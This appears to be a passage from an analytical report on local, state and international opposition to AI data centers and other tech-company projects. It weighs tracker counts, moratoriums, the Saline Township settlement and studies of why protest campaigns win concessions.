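The first nationwide day of protest against data centers in the United States, on July 18, 2026, was also conventional. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reported that HumansFirst, a group co-founded by a former Tea Party leader, coordinated the rallies. Some were tiny. A skeptical observer counted 12 to 15 protesters in Charles Town, West Virginia, and found no rally in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's highest concentration of data centers (Lexington Institute's *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers*). A dozen people at a rally can't do much to a technology company, but they can make up a good part of the audience at a township meeting.

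### Why people object

Water is the most common complaint. A study summarized by Gizmodo found that opponents mentioned it in more than 40 percent of contested projects. Energy use and higher electricity prices came next. People also worry about noise, diesel generators, property values and the loss of farmland. Some of the Tucson protesters objected to what the computers would do, and said data centers like Project Blue ran technology that ICE used against immigrants.

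In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) found that secrecy drew more consistent criticism than any environmental harm. Gutierrez's team at Carbon Direct, a climate company, collected nearly 500 documents on seven disputes and used a language model to help sort the arguments in them. Residents complained about non-disclosure agreements, closed-door negotiations and developers who would not name the company that would use the building. Residents who don't know who will run a data center also have little reason to believe promises about its water use. The team chose the disputes for their variety, so they may not be typical.

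Opposition now extends well beyond the places where companies are building. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a June poll by Heatmap Pro in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centers near their homes. Fortune (2026) cited a consulting firm's finding that only 8 percent of opponents live near one. That percentage means little without the same figure for supporters. Opponents who live elsewhere can still be sincere, since people can object to a proposal before anyone builds it or worry about electricity prices across a whole region.

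People on the left and right often give different reasons for opposing data centers. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, which tracks the disputes, told Rogelberg that environmental damage motivates Democrats, while Republicans object to secrecy, utility rates and changes to an area's identity. A local campaign can use all of these arguments because its members only have to agree that the data center should not be built there.

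### What the trackers count

Most national figures come from two sources. Data Center Watch, run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Carbon Direct, now called Relae, counts projects that opposition has stopped.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports that the first quarter of 2026 was a record. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives Relae's figures for the third. Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot* gives the total for 2025, quoting a Bloomberg report.

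| Period | Source of count | What it includes | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Bloomberg report | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

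Data Center Watch knew of 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, by the end of March. The number then barely grew, to 843 in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Relae counted more than twice as many cancellations as the seven in the same quarter of 2025. The fall from 45 projects to 16 that quarter does not show that the movement collapsed, because Relae leaves out projects that are only delayed.

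Delays probably make up most of Data Center Watch's totals. Its first report, covering May 2024 to March 2025, found $64 billion in affected projects. *The $64 Billion Backlash* (Crosley, 2026) splits that into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the same share applied in the first quarter of 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion. A delay can be expensive for a developer, but most residents were asking for the project to be cancelled.

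Counts of cancellations alone are much lower, and they differ. Gutierrez found 46 canceled, withdrawn or stalled projects in the 28 months to mid-May 2026, but counted only AI data centers, which in most cases meant those of at least 100 megawatts. That total is inconsistent with Gutierrez's own breakdown of six cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in early 2026, which adds up to more than 46. In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate had nine canceled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

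The dollar figures are even weaker, because they add up what developers said their projects would be worth. The Saline data center has been valued at $4.8 billion, $16 billion and $43 billion at different times. If the township's refusal had held, a tracker could have reported any of these as the investment that residents stopped. Developers have usually spent little of this money when a project is canceled. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data center industry, found that cancellations typically come during land purchase, zoning or planning, and that construction had not begun in any of the cases it described. Misprints can also distort the totals. Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, put Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million, which must mean billion if a single quarter came to $64 billion.

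Data center projects are also delayed or fail for reasons other than local opposition. Axios reported that more than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* warned that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape" of regulation, power supply and market conditions. Gutierrez tried to avoid this problem by excluding projects that failed for other reasons, such as difficulty connecting to the grid.

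Both companies have some interest in making the threat look serious. 10a Labs sells the detailed version of its quarterly report, and Gutierrez advises developers to study a community before choosing a site, which is a kind of analysis Relae does. Many of the cases are public votes that anyone can check, so this interest is no reason to think the companies invented them. Of Relae's 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, seven were formal denials and four followed zoning bans. In the other five, the developer withdrew for reasons that are harder to tell.

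Earlier in the year, Natelli Investments withdrew a proposal for a 250-megawatt data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents had protested, petitioned and spoken at meetings. The company blamed changes to zoning rules that had delayed construction. The protests may also have contributed to the withdrawal if they helped bring about the new rules, which makes their effect difficult to determine.

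### Two towns that replaced their officials

The clearest evidence that residents can stop a project comes from Cascade Locks, Oregon. In June 2023, voters recalled two port authority officials who had supported a $100 million data center. The new board canceled the project the next month, according to Data Center Watch. The old board had backed it, so the recall almost certainly caused the cancellation.

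Residents of Warrenton, Virginia, faced a much larger company, Amazon, which wanted to build a data center there. In the November 2024 election, they voted out every town council member who supported the project, leaving only opponents on the council. In mid-2026, Gutierrez still listed the project among those that opposition had canceled or stalled. Other issues also affect local elections, so the cause of the defeats is less certain than in Cascade Locks, but it is hard to explain why every supporter lost if the data center wasn't the reason.

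In both places, opponents targeted the official who held the veto rather than the developer. In Luders's terms, an official's disruption cost is the risk of losing office. A few hundred angry voters can make that risk very high in a small town, though they could never do comparable damage to Amazon's sales. But the result lasts only as long as the veto, and a later council could change the zoning again.

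Gutierrez found that places that successfully opposed data centers were slightly whiter and had modestly higher incomes than the national average. Almost none were low-income communities or communities with more residents of color. Gutierrez had no comparison group of places where opposition failed, so we can't tell whether these communities lost their fights or faced fewer proposals.

### The refusal that failed in Saline Township

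Related Digital wanted Saline Township to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center that OpenAI and Oracle would use. At 21 million square feet, it would be the largest construction project in Michigan's history. Residents picketed and put up signs. The planning commission recommended against the rezoning because the site was prime farmland, the township's master plan put development elsewhere, and the project would bring noise and strain the emergency services. On September 10, 2025, the township board rejected the rezoning by four votes to one.

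Two days later, Related Digital and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which under Michigan law means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. Saline had no land zoned for industry, so they could argue that the township didn't allow data centers anywhere.

The township's annual budget was about $1 million, and its insurer would pay for a legal defense only up to a limit. Kelly Marion, the clerk, said homeowners might have had to pay tens of thousands of dollars in assessments if the township kept fighting and lost. Marion had cast the only vote for the project, and she told Goldman she did so because she didn't think the township could win. The township's lawyers also warned that the developer might get around local zoning by working with the University of Michigan.

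The board settled within weeks. A court-approved agreement let the project proceed in return for about $14 million in community benefits and limits on noise, water use and expansion. Construction began in November. Critics pointed out that the agreement had allowed an industrial project without formally rezoning the land, so residents could not demand a referendum.

The residents had made approval politically risky, but the lawsuit made refusal a greater risk. The refusal may still have been legal. The township's lawyer, David Landry, said a municipality needs a reason to say no, and the planning commission had given several, but no judge ever ruled on whether they were good enough. A township with even a little land zoned for industry would probably have been in a stronger position, because it could have said that it allowed such projects somewhere. Opponents of data centers may therefore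 do better to support zoning a site for them than to seek a ban everywhere, at least in states with laws like Michigan's.

Kathryn Haushalter, who lives across the road from the site, tried to reopen the case in December, arguing that the board had not properly approved the settlement in public. In February 2026 a judge refused to let her join the lawsuit, partly because she had applied late and the deal was already under way. Haushalter and several neighbors had also appealed to the township's zoning board. Such an appeal can halt construction automatically, but the zoning board had not heard theirs by May and the trucks kept coming. Another resident thought the developer had built quickly so it could tell challengers it was too late to stop.

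The settlement limited the township again in July, when the project asked for a $147 million tax break. The board approved about one-ninth of that amount by applying the break to only $4.8 billion of the data center's value (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). The township's attorney then warned that this cap violated the settlement, and the board voted 5–0 to remove it (Planet Detroit, 2026). That presumably restored the full $147 million, more than ten times what the township had won in benefits.

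Some residents blamed local officials, and one started a drive to recall three board members, including Marion. The treasurer resigned over death threats (404 Media's *Township Leader Resigns in Tears Over OpenAI Data Center Death Threats*).

### The developers' side

Lawsuits like the one in Saline are now a common response to local bans. TechRadar also mentions reports that private intelligence firms sell dossiers on critics of AI and data centers. Some supporters of the industry question whether the opposition is genuine. The investor Kevin O'Leary, who backs a $100 billion project in Utah, claimed that Chinese entities were funding national groups, but experts told Rogelberg there was little evidence of this.

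Other developers raise their offers. Anthropic is the intended user of a proposed data center in Lyon Township, Michigan. By July, the developer Verrus had submitted its fourth application for a site in that township, this time offering $10 million in community benefits and making promises about water, noise and lighting. Campaigners can win improvements this way even if they lose the vote, though some Lyon residents called the package inadequate.

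Data centers can bring jobs and tax revenue to the places that accept them. Governor Gretchen Whitmer said the Saline data center would create 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent on-site jobs and 1,500 more in the community. Oracle (2025) promised area schools $8 million a year and the township at least $1.6 million a year in tax revenue, more than its entire current budget. The landowners, descendants of farmers, had no plans to farm. They said they might otherwise have sold to a solar company or for large-scale housing, neither of which would have needed a zoning change.

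The tax break is large for the number of jobs. At $147 million, it comes to about $327,000 for each permanent job on the site, compared with $120,000 for each job Amazon promised in Queens. Including the 1,500 jobs expected elsewhere lowers the figure to about $75,000 per job, but the Queens figure excludes such jobs.

Water may be a weaker objection in Saline than many residents believe. Oracle says the cooling system will be closed and need filling only once (WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026)), and Related Digital compares the site's ongoing water use to that of an ordinary office building. If so, the neighbors' wells are at less risk from the cooling than from runoff or contamination. The objection about electricity is harder to settle. Oracle says it will pay its own costs, but that promise covers only one site, and studies cited by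 Rogelberg project that data centers together will raise wholesale electricity prices by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade.

Supporters also argue that the country needs the capacity to compete in AI. Demand is strong. In the main American markets, only 1.4 percent of data center space was vacant in the first half of 2026, despite record construction, according to Vincent's *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch* (2026). Local opposition has therefore not stopped the industry from growing, although the article lists local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber. The shortage also gives developers who lose one site a good reason to look for another.

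Saline's defeat made other Michigan towns more cautious. At least 19 municipalities in the state have since adopted moratoriums on new data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *After a $16 billion Stargate AI data center was built*. In July the city council in one of them, Wixom, unanimously refused a developer's request to lift its moratorium for a three-building project. A moratorium gives a town time to write rules before an application arrives, so it may leave the town better prepared for a lawsuit than Saline was. The moratoriums have not kept large data centers out of Michigan. In October the planning commission in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, approved the site plan for a one-gigawatt Google data center. House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, called this approval the last major permitting hurdle.

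## State and national limits on data centers, in the United States and abroad

A developer that loses a vote in one township can apply in the next, so opponents have also asked state and national governments to stop data centers. In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt permits for the largest data centers. Texas ordered two pauses in August and September. In November voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Most of the state limits are temporary and exempt projects well under way. Ireland and the Netherlands have had limits for longer, but companies there kept building under older contracts or in places that still allowed it.

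### New York's halt

In June 2026, both chambers of New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year moratorium on new permits for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, the bill would also require environmental assessments, labor protections, and separate electricity and water rates. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, had said municipalities should decide the matter. On July 14, she signed an executive order instead of the bill.

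The order directed the state's environmental department to stop reviewing permit applications for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. The halt lasts until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul said it would last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no fixed deadline. The order also has large exemptions. Developers can proceed if their applications were complete by July 14 or if they need only local approval. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, the order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

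The headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) gives the highest estimate of the immediate effect, $10 billion in halted development. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale* reported that the state had only four hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and 39 pending applications for more. But New York is a small market. Together with New Jersey, it had 657 megawatts in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275.

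Hochul changed her position within weeks of the legislature's vote, in an election year, so political pressure very probably moved her. Environmental groups had rallied at the Capitol in May and sent more than 60 memos supporting the bill. They got less than they wanted, because a developer can avoid the order by designing a 49-megawatt building. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that supporters rallied again in early December, when the bill was finally on its way to Hochul.

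### Two pauses in Texas

Texas matters far more to the industry. About a quarter of the country's planned AI construction is there, according to a CNN report cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment and called the state "the epicenter of AI development". By August 2026 he was saying that data center companies had brought the backlash on themselves by failing to win community support, according to *Data centers "dug their own grave," says Texas Gov. Greg Abbott* (Axios, 2026).

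On August 3 Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to audit data center projects before letting more of them move toward connecting to the grid. Customers had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times Texas's record demand, and data centers accounted for about 90 percent of new requests.

This pause stopped much less than the announcement suggested. Texas's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, called the order "all hat and no cattle". TechSpot noted that the pause exempted projects that bring their own power. On August 20 the commission let ERCOT keep processing projects, with conditional approvals, while it audited 250 to 300 of them. The law firm Pillsbury told its clients that Texas regulators "have not halted data center development".

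The grid operator, ERCOT, also had its own reasons to want an audit, since nobody expects developers to build all 474 gigawatts and it can't plan power lines without knowing which requests are serious. Texas might therefore have reviewed the projects even if residents had not complained. The protests better explain Abbott's language and a second order on September 21, which barred the state's environmental regulator from issuing permits to data center projects until the audits were complete. ERCOT expected to finish its audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

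Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to halt new permits until the legislature protected residents' electricity bills and water and gave them a say over where data centers go. Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, reported that the legislature meets in January. Its session runs to mid-2027, so a halt could last at least several months. A halt on new permits may not help people who object to sites already under construction, such as Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt complex meant mostly to serve Anthropic.

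### Maine's veto

Maine nearly acted before either state. In April 2026 its legislature passed LD 307, which would have barred state and local permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on April 24. Its supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

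The disagreement was over a data center that a developer wanted to put in a former mill in the town of Jay. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce asked for an exemption for the project, but lawmakers refused to add one. Mills (2026) wrote in the veto letter that she would have signed the bill if it had included the exemption. Supporters of the moratorium could therefore have had nearly all of it by exempting the Jay project. They did get a smaller measure when Mills signed a separate bill that excludes data centers from the state's business tax incentives (State of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*).

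| Measure | Size covered | What it stops | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine bill, vetoed | Over 20 MW | State and local permits | November 2027 |
| New York bill, unsigned | Over 20 MW | New permits | After one year |
| New York order, July | 50 MW or more | State environmental permits | When a study is finished |
| Texas order, August | Generally 75 MW or more | Final grid approvals | When an audit is finished |
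| Texas order, September | All data center projects | State environmental permits | When audits are finished |

### The ballot measures of November 2026

After the Maine veto, opponents in many places turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. On November 3 there were 41 local votes on data centers in ten states. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the results. In Ohio, which had 21 of the votes, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centers. All seven Illinois votes went against data centers, though some were only advisory. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. The only vote that did not go against data centers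 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

*Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters in Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it.

The places that voted were not representative of the country. Most were small or rural communities, as Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities* notes, and a question usually reaches the ballot because people already feel strongly about it. But polls of broader groups also found opposition to data centers. In an NBC News exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary statewide ban on construction. Campaigners had proposed a permanent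 ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more in Ohio, but the measures decided in November were all local.

It is less clear that data centers decided elections for higher office. Newsweek found that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that day, so the difference may partly reflect party. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) had already found, in September, limited evidence that the issue consistently determined who won. Politicians may still act on the belief that data centers decided these races.

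### Calls for a national moratorium

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress to halt the construction of new data centers nationwide. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont also called for a halt that month, arguing that it would give democracy time to catch up with AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in March 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but to enact the bill they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump called even Governor Greg Abbott's limited crackdown in Texas an economic "mistake", according to Fortune (2026).

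No governor can stop developers from building in another state, but a national halt would. Developers could still build abroad, where some governments imposed limits several years earlier.

### Dublin, Zeewolde and Cerrillos

Ireland's limits came mainly from its energy regulator and its grid operator. Data centers used 5 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14 percent in 2021, according to its Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the regulator told network operators to consider, before connecting a data center, whether the local grid was under strain and whether the site could generate its own power. EirGrid, the transmission operator, then indicated that it would accept no new data centers around Dublin until 2028.

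Climate groups had campaigned for a ban on data centers, and councillors in South Dublin voted for one in 2022, but the national government made them remove it. The fear of power shortages therefore achieved more than the campaign did. It also gave local planners a legally credible reason to refuse projects. In August 2024, South Dublin's council turned down another Google data center, citing a lack of grid capacity and on-site renewable power.

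Companies that already had connection agreements kept building, so data centers' share of Irish electricity rose to 22 percent in 2024. Annual growth in their consumption slowed from 31 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The connection limits probably contributed, although percentage growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the halt, which had lasted about four years, with a policy that lets new data centers connect if they provide enough generation or storage to match their demand.

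In the Netherlands, opponents defeated Meta's plan to build the country's largest data center on 166 hectares of farmland at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The local council approved the zoning in December 2021. Residents, farmers and environmental activists objected to the loss of land and to giving so much renewable electricity to one company. In March 2022 a local party that opposed the data center came first in the council election. The Dutch state owned part of the land, and the Senate urged the government not to sell it yet. Meta paused the project that month and abandoned it in July.

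Protest deserves more credit here than in Ireland, because it turned a local plan into a national dispute and helped change the council. But opponents could also appeal to the state, which could block the project because Meta needed its land. In February 2022 the government had separately halted new hyperscale data centers in most of the country, and it later made that restriction permanent. It exempted two northern areas where Google and Microsoft already had large sites. Zeewolde kept its farmland, but the Netherlands continued to host big data centers, and Microsoft's were still drawing protests in 2026.

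In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, Google planned a $200 million data center that could draw up to 169 liters of water a second, during a drought that had lasted about a decade. A residents' group called MOSACAT campaigned against the project over its water use, but the environmental authorities approved it in 2020. Opponents challenged the approval, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September Google said it would drop the approved design and start again with air cooling, which uses far less water.

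The court could force Google to reconsider, which the residents could not do by themselves, but the residents had raised the objection and pressed it for five years. They mainly won a change of design, and the industry kept growing around Santiago. Google continued to run its older data center in another district, and Microsoft opened a group of data centers in the region in 2025.

### Where stopped projects go

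The published counts of stopped American projects don't include what the developers built afterwards, so nobody can yet calculate how many projects moved. The best-documented relocation is from Singapore to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used too much land and electricity, and began allowing a few again in 2022. Over the next few years, Johor went from almost no data centers to several hundred megawatts of them. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of these anyway, but many serve customers in Singapore. Singapore's government imposed the pause without much pressure from protesters, but there is no reason to think companies would respond differently to a pause that protesters had won.

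The evidence from Zeewolde is weaker. Meta announced a €1 billion data center in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in the same month that it paused the Dutch project. This shows that a company of Meta's size works on several sites at once and can lose one and continue with the others, but it doesn't show that the Spanish site replaced the Dutch one, because Meta must have been planning the Spanish site well before the pause.

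In the United States, lawyers and local officials expect developers to move. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond advised companies to consider whether New York's order justified changing their locations. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal but adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had approached nearby towns. Independence County, Arkansas, has no specific project either but has banned data centers through 2031.

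Companies find it harder to move data center projects elsewhere as more places restrict them. Legislators in 14 states introduced moratorium bills between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch. In September even the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's main data center hub, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline shown beside Data Center Dynamics' *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Goldman Sachs estimated after the election that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned American capacity, which would leave more than half in states unlikely to do so.

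Developers can also stay where they are and change how they get power. Texas exempted projects that supply their own electricity, and Ireland's new policy practically requires it. This often means burning gas on site. Supplying their own power may help households worried about their electricity bills but hurt neighbors worried about noise and air pollution.

Construction in the main American markets was at a record in the first half of 2026 despite the opposition, though builders might have started more without it. The New York and Texas orders came after that period, and a data center takes years to plan and build, so any effect of the orders would show up in 2027 or later.

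### Why $198 billion is not a share of $3 trillion

By Data Center Watch's count, opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026. In October, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* reported Bloomberg's estimate of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The $198 billion equals 6.6 percent of $3 trillion, but this is not the share of the AI build-out that protest has disrupted, because the first figure is the value of projects blocked or delayed in six months and the second is an estimate of five companies' future spending.

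The $3 trillion covers five companies, many countries and leases of up to 30 years. It includes energy, equipment and some items unrelated to data centers. The sums for disrupted projects cover only the United States, but they include developers of every kind, and each quarter's figure counts only the projects affected that quarter. They are also based on developers' announcements, often for projects so preliminary that the $3 trillion probably never included them.

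Totals of blocked investment can also overstate the effect on the industry when developers relocate. If a county refuses a $10 billion data center and the developer builds the same thing 100 miles away a year later, a tracker would correctly record $10 billion as blocked. But the company's total spending would hardly change, and the effect on the industry would be a one-year delay to one building.

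A better measure would use megawatts instead of dollars. It would compare the capacity that opponents kept from opening in a given country and year, minus replacements built elsewhere, with the capacity that would have opened without opposition. Nobody has published that figure for the United States. Researchers could start with the 16 projects that Relae lists as stopped in the third quarter of 2026 and check in a few years what each developer built instead.

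## Patterns across the cases and what studies of protest add

The table below compares 13 campaigns, or groups of campaigns, against technology companies and surveillance. The last column grades only the evidence that protest caused the concession, not how much the concession mattered.

| Campaign | Main demand | Main tactic | Concession | Durability | Substitution | Evidence that protest caused it |
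|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco shuttles | Tech money for housing and transit | Blocking buses | $6.8 million for transit passes; cap on stops | Passes for two years; permit program continues | None needed, as buses kept running | Moderate for the donation, weak for the permits |
| Google campus, Berlin | Leave the site | Noise protests, brief occupation | Google gave up the site | Since 2018 | Google bought another Berlin building | Moderate |
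| Amazon in Queens | Cancel the subsidized campus | Lobbying, hearings | Amazon withdrew | Since 2019 | Virginia, Nashville, later Manhattan | Strong for the opposition as a whole |
| Project Maven | Cancel the contract | Staff letter, resignations | No renewal; weapons pledge | Pledge lasted under seven years | Palantir and others | Strong |
| Google's 2026 Pentagon deal | Refuse it | Staff letter | None | – | – | – |
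| Amazon face recognition | Stop sales to police | Petitions, public tests | Pause on police use | Since 2020 | Police used other suppliers | Strong for the George Floyd protests, moderate for the campaign |
| Amazon's hosting for ICE | Stop it | Petitions, sit-ins | None | – | – | – |
| Project Nimbus | Cancel the contract | Office sit-ins | None | – | – | – |
| Microsoft and Israel | End all military work | Disrupted events, camp, sit-in | Some services cut to one unit | Since 2025 | Data reportedly bound for Amazon | Moderate for the campaign, weak for the sit-in |
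| NSA surveillance | End mass surveillance | March, online protest | End of bulk phone collection | Since 2015 | Other NSA programs continued | Weak |
| Flock cameras | End local contracts | Hearings, petitions | About 280 governments left | Under two years so far | A few switched supplier | Moderate, varies by town |
| Local data center fights | Refuse the project | Hearings, elections | Dozens of projects stopped | Weeks in Saline, years elsewhere | Mostly unknown | Strong in Cascade Locks, mixed elsewhere |
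| State data center limits | Halt construction | Lobbying, rallies | Temporary halts in New York and Texas | Months so far | Too early to tell | Fairly strong in New York, weaker in Texas |

Ten of the 13 cases brought some concession. Opponents got most of what they had asked for in only four, all of which concerned a particular place: a building in Berlin, a campus in Queens, a town's own cameras or the site of a data center. A company can lose one place and carry on elsewhere, which makes such a demand easier to win but also limits what it changes. Demands that applied to a company's business everywhere, such as ending all work for a military, usually won protesters little or nothing of what they wanted.

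### Five explanations and the cases that fit them worst

The amount of disruption did not decide these disputes. The strongest counterexample is Queens, where Amazon gave up its campus although its opponents mostly lobbied and went to hearings. The Nimbus sit-ins were more disruptive and won nothing. But the table can't show that disruption is useless, because none of these protests disrupted a company very much. In Luders's 2006 article on the civil rights movement, a Woolworth's manager in Greensboro, North Carolina, reported that the 1960 sit-ins had cost the store some $200,000 and that its profits had halved that year. No protest in the table did comparable damage to Google, Amazon or Microsoft.

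Whether someone outside the company could veto its plans explains more of the outcomes. In Cascade Locks, Warrenton and Zeewolde, voters replaced officials whose approval a company needed, and in Queens a critic nearly gained a veto. Saline Township fits this pattern worst. Its board refused the data center but gave in when it was sued, which suggests that a veto helps little if its holder can't afford to defend it. Protesters can also win without a veto holder. Google left Kreuzberg nearly a year after it had its building permit, and no outside body could have stopped Maven.

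The explanation that fits the most cases is that companies conceded when they had little to lose. Google earned trivial sums from Maven, as Amazon did from police face recognition, and in Berlin Google gave up one building and kept its office. Nimbus fits worst if only revenue counts, since that contract was also small for Google and Google kept it anyway. It fits if the potential losses include the lawsuit and the loss of trust that Google would have risked by breaking the contract. Adding losses after the fact can make this explanation fit anything, but it is fair here because Google had accepted the contract's terms years before the sit-ins. Queens is then the hardest case to explain, since Amazon walked away from incentives worth up to $3 billion.

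Several concessions, including Microsoft's and many of the Flock cancellations, followed newly exposed evidence. Amazon's work for ICE fits this pattern least well. Activists exposed Amazon's hosting for ICE in 2018 and WIRED exposed more of it in 2026, and Amazon then won a far larger contract. The successful exposures may have worked because they revealed a broken rule or promise. Microsoft's terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, Google's executives had called Maven a one-off, and towns discovered that distant police departments were searching their cameras. The ICE reports showed Amazon expanding work it had never promised to avoid.

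The last explanation is that companies give way to employees they can't easily replace. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's argument that high demand for scarce AI talent gave AI workers the bargaining power they used against Maven. It also notes some evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from staff. This explanation fits Google's 2026 Pentagon agreement worst, because the company signed even though AI researchers were still scarce, and scarcity helps employees only if managers believe they will leave.

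Two of these explanations together account for more of the cases in the table than any single one does. Companies mostly gave way when they had little to lose by conceding and when people they depended on had turned against them, such as engineers at Google or local officials in data center disputes. Google's Nimbus contract and Amazon's work for ICE did not meet the first condition, and the 2026 Pentagon deal probably met neither. This combination is close to Luders's model, with the added detail that the people whose actions hurt the company are often not the protesters.

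Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, reached a similar view from a different set of disputes. They started with 87 cases from earlier studies, the press and a public database of AI incidents, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable company or institution. The cases include Maven, Nimbus, lawsuits over chatbots, and the British students who forced the government to withdraw an exam-grading algorithm. Two researchers coded each dispute from news reports, official statements and legal documents. Pi and colleagues found five factors that shaped the outcomes: how visible and traceable the harm was, how broad the coalition was, what the institution would lose and what alternatives it had, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how campaigners framed the problem. Success usually needed several of these at once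 and was often partial or reversible.

Pi and colleagues also categorized how institutions respond, and most of the categories appear in the disputes at Google and Amazon. Amazon justified its face recognition technology when the ACLU criticized it, and told reporters who asked about Israel that it had no view of what customers did. Google restricted protest by closing internal forums. The study is a useful catalog of what protesters should expect, but a weaker test of causes, because five factors that interact and change over time can be fitted to almost any result in 43 cases once the result is known.

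### Protests and share prices

Every listed company has a share price, so researchers can use share prices to study protests beyond the small number of famous cases. Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs*, studied 342 protests against publicly traded companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company, they used a 239-day period to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market. They then added up the daily differences between actual and expected returns, from 20 days before the protest to five days after it. They started that early because investors often hear about a protest in advance.

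On average, the shares did about 1 percent worse than expected. But some of those companies had also announced earnings, layoffs or other important news in the same weeks. When King and Soule left these cases out, 274 protests remained and the average shortfall was 0.4 percent. Chance alone would produce a result that strong nearly 6 percent of the time, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Over a shorter period of 11 days, the shortfall was 0.24 percent, which meets the standard. There is therefore reasonable evidence of some effect, but the 1 percent figure probably overstates it.

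The subject of a protest mattered more to share prices than its size. Shares did about 4 percentage points worse after protests over labor issues than after otherwise similar protests, and about 5.6 points worse after protests over consumer issues. Each additional paragraph of coverage in the Times was associated with a further drop of 0.1 points. The number of protesters, the number of organizations involved and the presence of a boycott made no clear difference. By this reasoning, investors should worry most about Ring's customers returning their doorbells, less about Google's 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, and least about a sit-in over a foreign military contract.

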